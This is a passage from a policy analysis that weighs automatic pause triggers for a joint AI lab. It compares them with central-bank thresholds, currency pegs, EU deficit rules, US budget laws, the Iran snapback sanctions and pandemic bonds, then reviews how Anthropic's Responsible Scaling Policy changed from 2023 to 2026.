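Both banks had insisted that their numbers were thresholds, not triggers. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, explained the difference in *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). Crossing the threshold would only make it appropriate for the committee to consider whether the wider economy justified raising interest rates. It wouldn't raise them automatically.

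The banks restricted themselves on only one side of their thresholds. The Fed promised not to raise rates while unemployment was above 6.5%, but it could do as it liked once unemployment fell below that. A pause clause works the other way round, leaving the lab free until a model reaches the threshold and then requiring it to act. Among the designs for a joint lab, a forced vote is closest to the banks' approach, though it is stricter because it sets a date.

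A trigger would have made the Fed raise rates in the spring of 2014. Inflation was below the Fed's 2% goal then, and it still was when the Fed raised rates about twenty months later (Federal Reserve, 2015). In 2012, 13 of the Fed's 19 policymakers had correctly expected the first rise to come in 2015, even though their forecast of unemployment was wrong by about a year.

The British threshold had a similar fault. When unemployment was 7.1%, the Bank of England thought only about half of the economy's spare capacity came from unemployment above its sustainable level. Most of the rest came from people who had jobs but wanted longer hours, who aren't counted as unemployed. The Bank had chosen the unemployment rate partly because it was steady, rarely revised and easy to understand.

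Neither bank ended up with too much inflation in the months after it chose to keep rates low. That is evidence against the sceptical view that they simply gave in to temptation, which should have pushed inflation too high, although both did use their freedom in only one direction. British inflation was 1.6% in March 2014, below the 2% target. It had reached 3% by the time the Bank of England raised rates, mainly because the pound fell after the vote to leave the European Union (Bank of England, 2017).

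The two banks' experience supports the argument that founders can choose a sensible number and still see it reached before the conditions they expected it to signal. It is weaker evidence against a trigger for a joint lab, because a central bank that waits too long will usually see inflation start to rise and can then raise rates, while a lab that keeps training a dangerous model may get no such warning. The banks also never had to do anything painful when unemployment crossed the threshold, so their experience is little evidence of whether members would keep a promise to pause.

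Dropping the numbers from the guidance did little visible damage. The Bank of England's May 2014 *Inflation Report* found that financial markets had hardly reacted to the change, although Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts had called the new version confusing. In the United States, one policymaker, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he believed it weakened the credibility of the promise to bring inflation back up to 2% (Federal Reserve, 2014).

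At a 2014 press conference, Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, gave a different reason for the change (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). As unemployment neared 6.5%, people wanted to know how the Fed would decide what to do after that, and they couldn't learn this from the threshold. Similarly, if a pause clause had no restart condition, outsiders wouldn't know how the lab would decide when to resume.

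### A peg that lasted too long

Argentina made a much stricter promise in 1991, when a law fixed the peso at one US dollar after a period of hyperinflation. The system worked much like a currency board, which issues local money only if it holds enough foreign currency to back it. So the central bank could no longer print pesos to pay the government's bills.

Argentina's peg worked at first. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's own decisions, called it "very successful" at ending hyperinflation. But when a recession began in 1998, the peg prevented Argentina from devaluing the peso to help its exporters or creating money to support its banks. The government kept the peg through more than three years of recession, then defaulted on its debt in December 2001 and gave up the peg the following month.

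The Joint Economic Committee's *Argentina's Economic Crisis* (2003), written for the US Congress, reports that the economy shrank by 28% between 1998 and 2002. In 2002, inflation was 41%, unemployment was 23.6%, and 57.5% of Argentines were poor. The peg did not cause all of this, since the government had also borrowed heavily. *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2014) concludes that the currency board brought stable prices but no discipline over public spending.

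They also point out that the promise of one peso per dollar encouraged people to save and borrow in dollars, which made sense while it held. People who had trusted the promise more lost more when it ended. The peso fell to 3.90 per dollar in June 2002, according to the IMF, so a company with a foreign debt of $1,000 needed 3,900 pesos to repay it instead of 1,000.

Argentina's law had no way to loosen the currency peg gradually in an emergency, so the government had to choose between keeping it and scrapping it. A joint lab with a rigid pause clause could face the same choice. It might be worse off, since a charter is harder to change than a national law, and members who couldn't tolerate a pause might ignore the charter or leave. These risks are a practical reason to include an escape clause, even one that is hard to use.

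### The Swiss promise that ended without warning

In September 2011, investors worried about the euro were buying Swiss francs, which made Swiss exports expensive. The Swiss National Bank announced that it would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to keep the euro at 1.20 francs or higher. This promise was easier to believe than Argentina's, because Argentina needed dollars to defend the peso and could run out of them, while the Swiss bank needed only francs, which it could create.

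The Swiss National Bank abandoned its minimum exchange rate against the euro on 15 January 2015. The euro had been weakening, and the bank's chairman, Jordan (2015), said in a speech, *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, that defending the minimum would have required currency purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude". Zurbrügg (2015), in *After the minimum exchange rate*, added that monetary policies in the major economies had begun to diverge. The bank could have kept buying, but it no longer thought the policy was worth the risk.

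Treasury & Risk's *Swiss National Bank Unexpectedly Scraps Cap on Franc* (2015) noted that the bank's officials had called the cap necessary only days before they dropped it. They could hardly have hinted at a change, because investors would have rushed to buy francs while they were still cheap, and the bank would have had to sell them. The surprise was expensive for those who had relied on the promise. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling*, the frantic trading took $100 billion off the value of Switzerland's largest companies.

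Members of a joint lab could have a similar reason to hide their doubts about pausing. If rivals are holding back because they expect the lab to pause, they will stop holding back as soon as a member admits it may vote to continue. Rivals should therefore give little weight to members' reassurances and look at what the members would lose by pausing.

Argentina and Switzerland both kept their promises for years after those promises became a burden, longer than the simplest theory of time inconsistency would predict. They gave up when the burden kept growing and nobody could say when it would stop. These cases suggest that a ninety-day pause has a reasonable chance of surviving. An open-ended pause is much more doubtful if rivals outside the lab are still working, because the burden on members grows each month.

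### How the Bundesbank missed its targets and kept its reputation

From 1975 until the euro replaced the mark, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced each year how fast it wanted the supply of money to grow. It worked out the target roughly like this:

money growth = acceptable inflation + growth in the economy's capacity − change in velocity

Velocity is how often the average mark changes hands in a year. If the bank would accept 2% inflation and expected capacity to grow by 2.5% and velocity to fall by 1%, it would aim for money growth of 5.5%.

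The Bundesbank missed about half of its money-growth targets, yet it had one of the best reputations of any central bank. One reason is that the target was only a means to low inflation, and Germans could see that inflation was low. In *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Ilian Mihov found that the bank's decisions fitted a policy of controlling inflation better than one of controlling money. When the two goals conflicted, the bank usually put inflation first.

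The bank also used the same formula to explain its misses in public. If it said that velocity had changed unexpectedly, for example, outsiders could check the claim against the figures. The public remembered how hyperinflation had wiped out savings in the 1920s and supported the bank, so a government that attacked it risked losing votes.

This helps explain why breaking a rule ruined Argentina's credibility but did little damage to the Bundesbank's. Argentina had promised to hold the exchange rate itself, so it broke the whole promise when it abandoned the peg. The Swiss case is between the two. Investors had good reason to distrust the Swiss National Bank's next promise about the franc, but no reason to think it had become less committed to controlling inflation.

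To behave like the Bundesbank, a lab would tell outsiders that its real aim was safety and that it might sometimes work past a threshold if it could explain why. But outsiders can't observe safety the way Germans could observe prices, because a lab that takes a serious risk without causing harm looks the same as a careful one. They can only check whether the lab paused when it had promised to, so breaking that promise would be more like ending Argentina's peg than missing a money target.

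### Independence instead of a rule

The Bundesbank's record suggests another approach: choose the right people, protect them from politicians and let them decide. The best-known evidence is in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They scored central banks in 16 rich countries on factors such as who appointed the governors and whether the bank had to lend to the government, then compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988.

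Countries with the most independent central banks had the lowest inflation. It averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent banks. Alesina and Summers found no sign that countries with independent banks had slower growth or higher unemployment.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the pattern doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that opposition to inflation from banks and other powerful groups led governments both to keep it low and to make the central bank independent. The law can also be a poor guide to how independent a central bank is in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor lost the job was a better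 predictor of inflation.

Later studies have mostly found that central bank independence does lower inflation, though the effect depends on circumstances. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled many earlier studies and still found this effect after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies.

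The most useful of these studies for a joint lab is by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson (2008). They reasoned that central bank independence should help most where politicians face moderate limits on their power. It should do little where limits are strong, because policy there is already reasonable, or where limits are very weak, because politicians will ignore the law granting it. Their data broadly fitted these predictions.

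A lab's member governments would face few outside limits, so its safety board could end up independent in law but not in practice. The charter could reduce that risk by giving board members long fixed terms, their own budget and strong protection against dismissal. The board would also need a narrow mandate. Central bankers have usually had one or two goals that anyone can measure, whereas a board that had to weigh safety against the lab's lead over its rivals could much more easily justify whatever it did.

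An independent central bank can still break a particular promise. The Swiss National Bank was among the most independent central banks in Alesina and Summers's study, and it used that independence to drop its limit on the franc suddenly. A lab's founders could reasonably trust an independent board to take danger seriously. But if they want rivals to hold back because they expect a pause at a stated threshold, the charter must also bar the board from ignoring that threshold.

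## How have automatic triggers worked in budgets, sanctions and disaster finance?

The members of a joint lab would have to keep their promises together, unlike a central bank, which makes its promises alone. Governments and legislatures have often tried to bind themselves as a group by making a painful step automatic when some condition is met. Four well-known attempts are the EU's limit on budget deficits, American laws that cut spending when the deficit grows, the UN's sanctions on Iran, and a World Bank bond designed to pay out in epidemics.

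### A deficit limit with a vote at every step

EU countries must avoid excessive budget deficits, which generally means keeping the yearly deficit to 3% of GDP or less. The limit matters most in the countries that share the euro, because heavy borrowing by one can hurt the others. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out the procedure as it stood in 2003:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tells the Council that a country's deficit looks excessive. The Council consists of ministers from the member states.
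2. The Council decides whether the deficit is excessive. If so, it recommends a correction and gives the country at most four months to act.
3. If the country doesn't act effectively, the Council may make its recommendations public.
4. If the country still doesn't act, the Council may give it notice to take the necessary measures by a deadline.
5. If the country ignores the notice, the Council may demand a deposit or impose a fine.

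A 1997 regulation set deadlines for the stages and provided that the Council "shall impose sanctions" once the conditions were met. This made the process sound much more automatic, but the conditions were themselves Council decisions, and each of the last three steps needed two thirds of the weighted votes.

By November 2003 the Commission thought that neither France nor Germany had done enough about its deficit. It asked the Council to give both countries notice to end their excessive deficits by 2005. In 2004 Germany would have to cut its deficit by 0.8% of GDP and France by 1%, after allowing for the state of the economy. The proposals failed in a Council vote on 25 November.

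France and Germany could vote on each other's cases but not on their own. In the vote on giving Germany notice, the other euro countries had 60 votes and needed 40 to pass it. France and Italy had ten each, so they could block it with any third government, even Luxembourg's. A joint lab would have the same weakness if two members wanted to keep working, each for its own reasons, and the charter excluded each of them only from votes about itself.

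The Council then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures for as long as France and Germany kept some new promises. France's deadline moved from 2004 to 2005. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court ruled that the Council had made no decision if it couldn't find a majority, and that no rule turned a missed deadline into a decision. The Court therefore had nothing to annul on that point. But it annulled the conclusions, because the Council could not invent its own procedure.

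Growth had been weaker than forecast, and the Commission did not contest the economic case for giving the two countries more time. The dispute was over who could grant it and on what terms. Supporters of discretion can reasonably say that the ministers were responding to real information. But that information also suited the governments that had broken the limit, so it is unclear from this case whether the ministers were swayed by the information or by those governments' interests.

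The ruling changed little for France and Germany, which paid no fines. Both later got their deficits under 3%, and the Council closed the procedures in 2007.

### Reverse voting and a fine of zero

In 2011, after the Greek debt crisis, the EU filled the gap the Court had found. Under a new rule called reverse voting, a fine the Commission recommended for a euro country took effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejected it within ten days. In the earlier example of a ten-member lab, four members could block a penalty under the old EU method, but it would take seven under reverse voting.

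The first serious test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not acted effectively on their deficits. The normal fine was 0.2% of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain, but the Commission could recommend a smaller fine, or none, if economic circumstances were exceptional or the country made a good case for leniency. Both countries asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed in August.

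Reverse voting makes it hard for governments to reject what the Commission recommends, but it does nothing if the Commission doesn't want to punish anyone. The reform moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which also has to work with those governments on everything else. A lab's charter could avoid this problem by letting its evaluation board decide whether a model has crossed the threshold but not whether a pause should follow.

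A fine also makes a deficit larger, so the Commission had a defensible reason to waive it for a country that was short of money. The Council had fined Spain about €19 million in 2015, but that was for misreported spending figures from the region of Valencia. Unlike a fine for a deficit, a pause directly reduces the danger that triggered it.

### American budget cuts

The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 was supposed to eliminate the American federal deficit by 1991. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero, and required cuts to most programmes if the deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a specified sum.

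The President's and Congress's budget offices would estimate the deficit and the required cuts. The Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, would review their figures and report the cuts to the President, who had to order them without changing the amounts.

The first cuts, of nearly $12 billion, took effect in March 1986. In July the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, and the Court held that Congress may not keep that power over an officer who carries out the law. The Court found that the role went beyond arithmetic because projecting revenue and spending required "independent judgment and evaluations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided*.

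The ruling left the deficit limits in place but left them without a certifier. The Act's fallback was for Congress itself to vote on the cuts, so a defect in one appointment turned an automatic trigger into an ordinary vote. Congress voted to keep the 1986 cuts. A joint lab could face a similar problem if a national court ruled that an international board had no right to order a company in that country to stop work. The founders would therefore need to settle the board's legal powers in each host country before relying on it.

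Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 by giving the certifying role to the President's budget office. It also raised the maximum deficit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

The new certifier worked for one of the politicians who wanted to avoid cuts. The law also tested the forecast deficit at the start of the budget year and required no cuts if the actual deficit turned out larger. An optimistic forecast was therefore the easiest way to comply. The limit for 1990 was $100 billion, but the deficit was about $221 billion. By then, the cuts needed to meet the next year's limit were so large that hardly anyone in Congress would accept them. In 1990 Congress replaced the fixed deficit limits with limits on spending and a rule against unfunded new laws.

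A later version of that rule, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, is still in force. The President's budget office keeps a running tally of how new laws affect the deficit. If the tally shows a net cost at the end of a session of Congress, the President must order cuts to a range of programmes, including Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people.

Congress has repeatedly cancelled or postponed these cuts. In December 2017 it passed a tax law with an estimated cost of about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and in the same week it used a spending bill to exempt the law from the tally. Such bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but they have still passed because neither party wants the cuts.

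That is a problem for any charter that relies on a supermajority rule to protect a pause. Requiring seven of ten votes to cancel a pause protects it when the members are divided, but not when all ten would rather continue, which is the case that worried Kydland and Prescott.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes otherwise

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions in return. The governments that negotiated the deal expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to punish Iran for breaking it. They therefore agreed that, if Iran was accused of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

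Under Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)*, any participant in the Iran nuclear deal may notify the Security Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has thirty days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions return. A permanent member's veto, which could normally block sanctions, therefore restores them. This mechanism, usually called "snapback", was set to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

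A participant can use the trigger if it believes Iran has broken the deal, and nobody has to certify the breach. This makes the trigger quick to use and hard to obstruct, but a lot depends on who counts as a participant.

That question came up in 2020, two years after the United States left the deal. Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant by name. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was breaking the agreement. According to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020), thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to say that the United States had given up its right to make this notification when it withdrew. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to act because the members disagreed.

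The trigger for restoring sanctions on Iran was automatic on paper, but it had no effect because the officials who had to respond didn't accept that it had fired. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who would normally help put them into effect, refused to act because of uncertainty about their status. CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* quotes his letter to the Security Council, which said it was not for the Secretary-General "to proceed as if no such uncertainty exists."

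The second attempt was more successful. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain gave notice, citing Iran's stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, along with banned equipment and inspectors' loss of access. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they used the thirty days to bargain, offering to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. By 10 September Iran had reached an agreement with the inspectors, but it contained no deadlines, and the Europeans weren't satisfied.

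On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later it rejected, by the same margin, a resolution that Russia and China had drafted in August to extend the deal by six months, as recorded in the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The default decided the outcome here. If the Europeans had needed a normal resolution to impose the sanctions, and members had held the same views, the nine opponents of relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Under reverse voting, Russia and China could block the sanctions only by finding nine votes for relief, and they had four.

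### After the Iran sanctions returned

Russia, China and Iran have raised objections that don't depend on how much uranium Iran has. Russia and China refuse to accept that the sanctions exist. They argue that the Europeans had no right to use the mechanism, partly because the Europeans had skipped the deal's own process for settling disputes. They also argue that everything in Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Iran had argued that the Europeans lost their status as participants by breaking their own commitments.

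The disagreement has been most damaging where the UN still needs ordinary votes. The return of the sanctions also revived a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. This time the UN's staff did put the committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and companies back online. But the committee needs a chair, and it agrees its reports by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China blocked a draft report, opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel. The Council couldn't agree on a chair.

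The panel never started work. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to renew its mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Two weeks later Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States is now seeking a separate group of countries to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

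So the drafters protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the people who would monitor them. A joint lab's charter could make the same mistake. An automatic pause would be much less useful if the board that checked compliance needed the council's approval for its budget, members or next term. The charter would have to provide for these in advance, perhaps by keeping the existing board in office until the council agreed on a new one.

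The mechanism has also failed so far to restore the limits on Iran's programme, even though the sanctions took effect on time. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as a reason to stop keeping its side of the deal. Inspectors had already lost access to the most sensitive sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), nearly all inspection stopped when the two countries attacked again in February 2026. It's hard to say how much the sanctions contributed to this, since the war would probably have ended most cooperation anyway.

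### Bonds that paid by formula

The World Bank's pandemic bonds came closest to a purely mechanical trigger. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of them to investors and arranged another $105 million of similar insurance. Investors received high interest, most of it paid by donor governments. If an epidemic met conditions set out in the contract, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would give it to poor countries to fight the disease.

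For an Ebola outbreak to qualify, it had to:

- have lasted at least twelve weeks
- have killed at least 250 people
- have killed at least 20 people in a second country
- still be growing.

A private company that models disasters did the calculation from published case counts. No government or investor had a vote.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid nothing, because only a few people died across the border in Uganda, well short of the 20 required. Donors had also funded a smaller cash window in the same World Bank facility for cases that the insurance missed. Officials could use their judgement there, and the window provided about $60 million.

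The COVID-19 rules also required a twelve-week wait and a fast enough growth in cases. The calculation confirmed a payment in mid-April 2020, about eleven weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. Sixty-four countries shared $196 million. The bonds matured that summer, and the Bank did not issue more.

The conditions were strict because investors had to estimate their chance of losing money before they bought the bonds, and they could do that only if the conditions were precise and based on past outbreaks. The waiting period and the second-country requirement protected investors from paying for outbreaks that ended by themselves, but also meant that the money could arrive too late or not at all. A trigger with a similar delay would be useless to an AI lab, since the hypothetical training run in the earlier examples takes about a week.

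Everyone did what the contract required in both cases. The trigger's faults were in its conditions. The cash window helped because someone could respond to a danger the founders hadn't described properly, which is the same reason supporters of member votes give.

### Comparing the four

The table separates episodes that used the same rule, because several rules worked differently the second time.

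| Episode | Did the trigger fire? | Did anyone override it? | Was the dispute about facts or authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficits, 2003 | No, the Council lacked the votes for the next step | The Council also suspended the procedures, but the Court annulled this | Authority |
| EU deficits, 2016 | Yes | The Commission recommended fines of zero and the Council agreed | Neither; the argument was over leniency |
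| Gramm–Rudman–Hollings, 1985–90 | Yes, first in 1986 | Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and dropped them in 1990 | Authority at first, then facts, because of optimistic forecasts |
| Pay-as-you-go, since 2010 | The tally has repeatedly called for cuts | Congress cancelled or postponed them | Neither; Congress didn't want the cuts |
| Iran sanctions, 2020 | Only according to the United States | Nobody needed to, since other states ignored it | Authority |
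| Iran sanctions, 2025 | Yes | No, but Russia and China don't recognise it | Authority |
| Pandemic bonds, Ebola | No, too few deaths in a second country | No | Neither |
| Pandemic bonds, COVID-19 | Yes, in April 2020 | No | Neither |

In these cases, governments mostly agreed on facts such as the size of a deficit or a uranium stockpile, but fought over who could act on them. That is some reason for a joint lab's charter to define who may start, certify and end a pause as carefully as it defines the threshold. For example, the charter should specify whether a member that has given notice to leave can still start a pause. But a lab would probably see more disputes about facts, because measuring what an AI model can do is much harder than counting deaths or weighing uranium.

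The Iran sanctions in 2025 and the COVID-19 payment are the two clearest cases of a trigger doing what its text required. Neither consequence needed a vote in favour. That can't be enough by itself, because the pay-as-you-go cuts don't need one either and Congress keeps cancelling them. The difference seems to be whether the people who dislike the consequence can cancel it. Russia and China couldn't find nine votes to stop the sanctions, and the bondholders had no vote, but Congress can cancel the cuts whenever enough of its members want to.

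Investors in the bonds had also handed over their money years earlier, so they couldn't refuse to pay, and the certifier applied a formula and couldn't change the consequence. The Iran sanctions had neither advantage. They took effect on time but have been much harder to enforce. A joint lab could copy the bonds by letting a neutral operator control its data centre, with standing instructions to stop a training run when the evaluation board certified that it had crossed a threshold. Members could still fight over the restart, but nobody would have to persuade a reluctant government to switch anything off.

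These patterns come from four cases chosen because they are well known, and triggers often become well known by going wrong, so the table can't show how often automatic triggers work. Counting its eight rows as eight separate tests would also be misleading, because pairs of rows share the same rule or the same institutions.

Other cases could easily give a better impression of automatic triggers. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a special committee failed to agree on other savings. The committee failed, and after a two-month delay about $85 billion of cuts began in March 2013. Both parties disliked the cuts, but they went ahead because the parties couldn't agree on a replacement.

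Triggers can also work without firing. A government that trims its budget to keep its deficit under 3% of GDP avoids the EU procedure, so it doesn't appear in any list of times the threshold was crossed. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose a class of rules before looking at the results, count every crossing, and estimate how many more there would have been without the rules.

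## What happened when AI companies set pause thresholds for themselves?

AI companies began setting pause thresholds for themselves in 2023, and their experience is the nearest thing to a real test of a trigger based on AI capabilities. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which was the first to set thresholds and has explained in some detail why it changed its mind.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

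Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI. The policy was a set of if-then commitments, which worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon.
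2. If a model reached a stated level, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
3. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and release until they were.

The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what such capable models would be like. The promise was therefore vaguest for the models most likely to require a pause.

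Anthropic had much more control over this policy than a council of states would have over a charter. It decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, and its board could change the rules. Version 1.0 also had an escape clause that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which would include a competitor slightly behind Anthropic with weaker security.

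The table shows the main changes to the policy, mostly from the record that Anthropic keeps on its website.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; a threshold for models that can copy themselves became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation |
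| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more pause commitment; public safety goals and regular Risk Reports instead |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a note that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | A trust that helps to govern the company may request outside reviews; revised threshold for new biological weapons |

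### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models couldn't help an amateur make a biological weapon, although nobody had proved that they could. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block anything that looks dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, thinks Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into giving dangerous help if the policy hadn't existed. Making the models harder to trick needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment showed them all that the company's leaders wanted it done. Anthropic (2026) described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable when it announced version 3.0 of the policy.

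But Anthropic also changed the standard in the month it had to meet it. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and Karnofsky thinks stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. Even so, a joint lab could get around a strict threshold in the same way if it could redefine the safeguards that let work continue.

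This is reasonable evidence that a company will follow its own trigger when that means an acceptable amount of extra work. But the safeguards were ready and Anthropic didn't have to pause, so it is no evidence that a company would follow a trigger that stopped its training.

### Neither low risk nor high risk

Anthropic hoped its thresholds would produce clear findings it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

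Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where test results don't show whether a risk is low or high, and gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow one.

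To learn more, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. Karnofsky describes it as a randomised controlled trial, so it presumably compared people who had a model's help with people who didn't. The results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time they end, so even a clear result would have been about an older model.

Anthropic in effect found two thresholds. At the first, a company can no longer show that the risk is low, and at the second, it can show that the risk is high. Anthropic crossed the first threshold for biological weapons in May 2025, and nine months later it still had no convincing evidence that it had crossed the second. Karnofsky thinks the gap between them could be vast. If a joint lab had to pause at the first threshold, it might stop years before it could convince a sceptical member that the danger was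 real.

A threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. It applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

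### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic said that ambiguity had made it harder to argue publicly that anyone should stop. It also said that governments were unlikely to require everyone to pause, because American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had put the company at any disadvantage, conceding that this situation "has not yet arisen".

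Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the safeguards for its policy's higher levels. The research organisation RAND has defined a security level meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Anthropic quoted RAND's view that this security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its policy's higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

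Karnofsky, speaking personally, gave a further reason. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which could have greatly harmed the company for little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

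Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, so he had an interest in justifying it. But his account is more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic, giving outsiders a reason to doubt the company's earlier findings. It is also consistent with the optimistic forecasts made under the American deficit law of the 1980s.

Williams and Freund describe three options that Anthropic had:

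- It could keep the commitment and actually pause when its safeguards weren't ready, which would let rivals get ahead.
- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little to the total risk.
- It could drop the commitment and explain why.

They prefer the third. Karnofsky objected to the second for a different reason. He expected that, in the present political climate, invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop such promises as soon as the promises became inconvenient.

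### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, the industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become much more likely, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

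The company's own plans are less demanding and don't require a pause. It will keep its safeguards against biological weapons at least as strong as those of May 2025. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company will run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all important development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish reports that outsiders review.

One exception is an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. Version 3.4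 still has an appendix of this kind.

Anthropic still accepts a binding pause in principle when it has a clear lead or when its competitors are equally careful. But the company itself judges whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Its promise to pause when it has a clear lead also ends as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant one.

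### Lost trust

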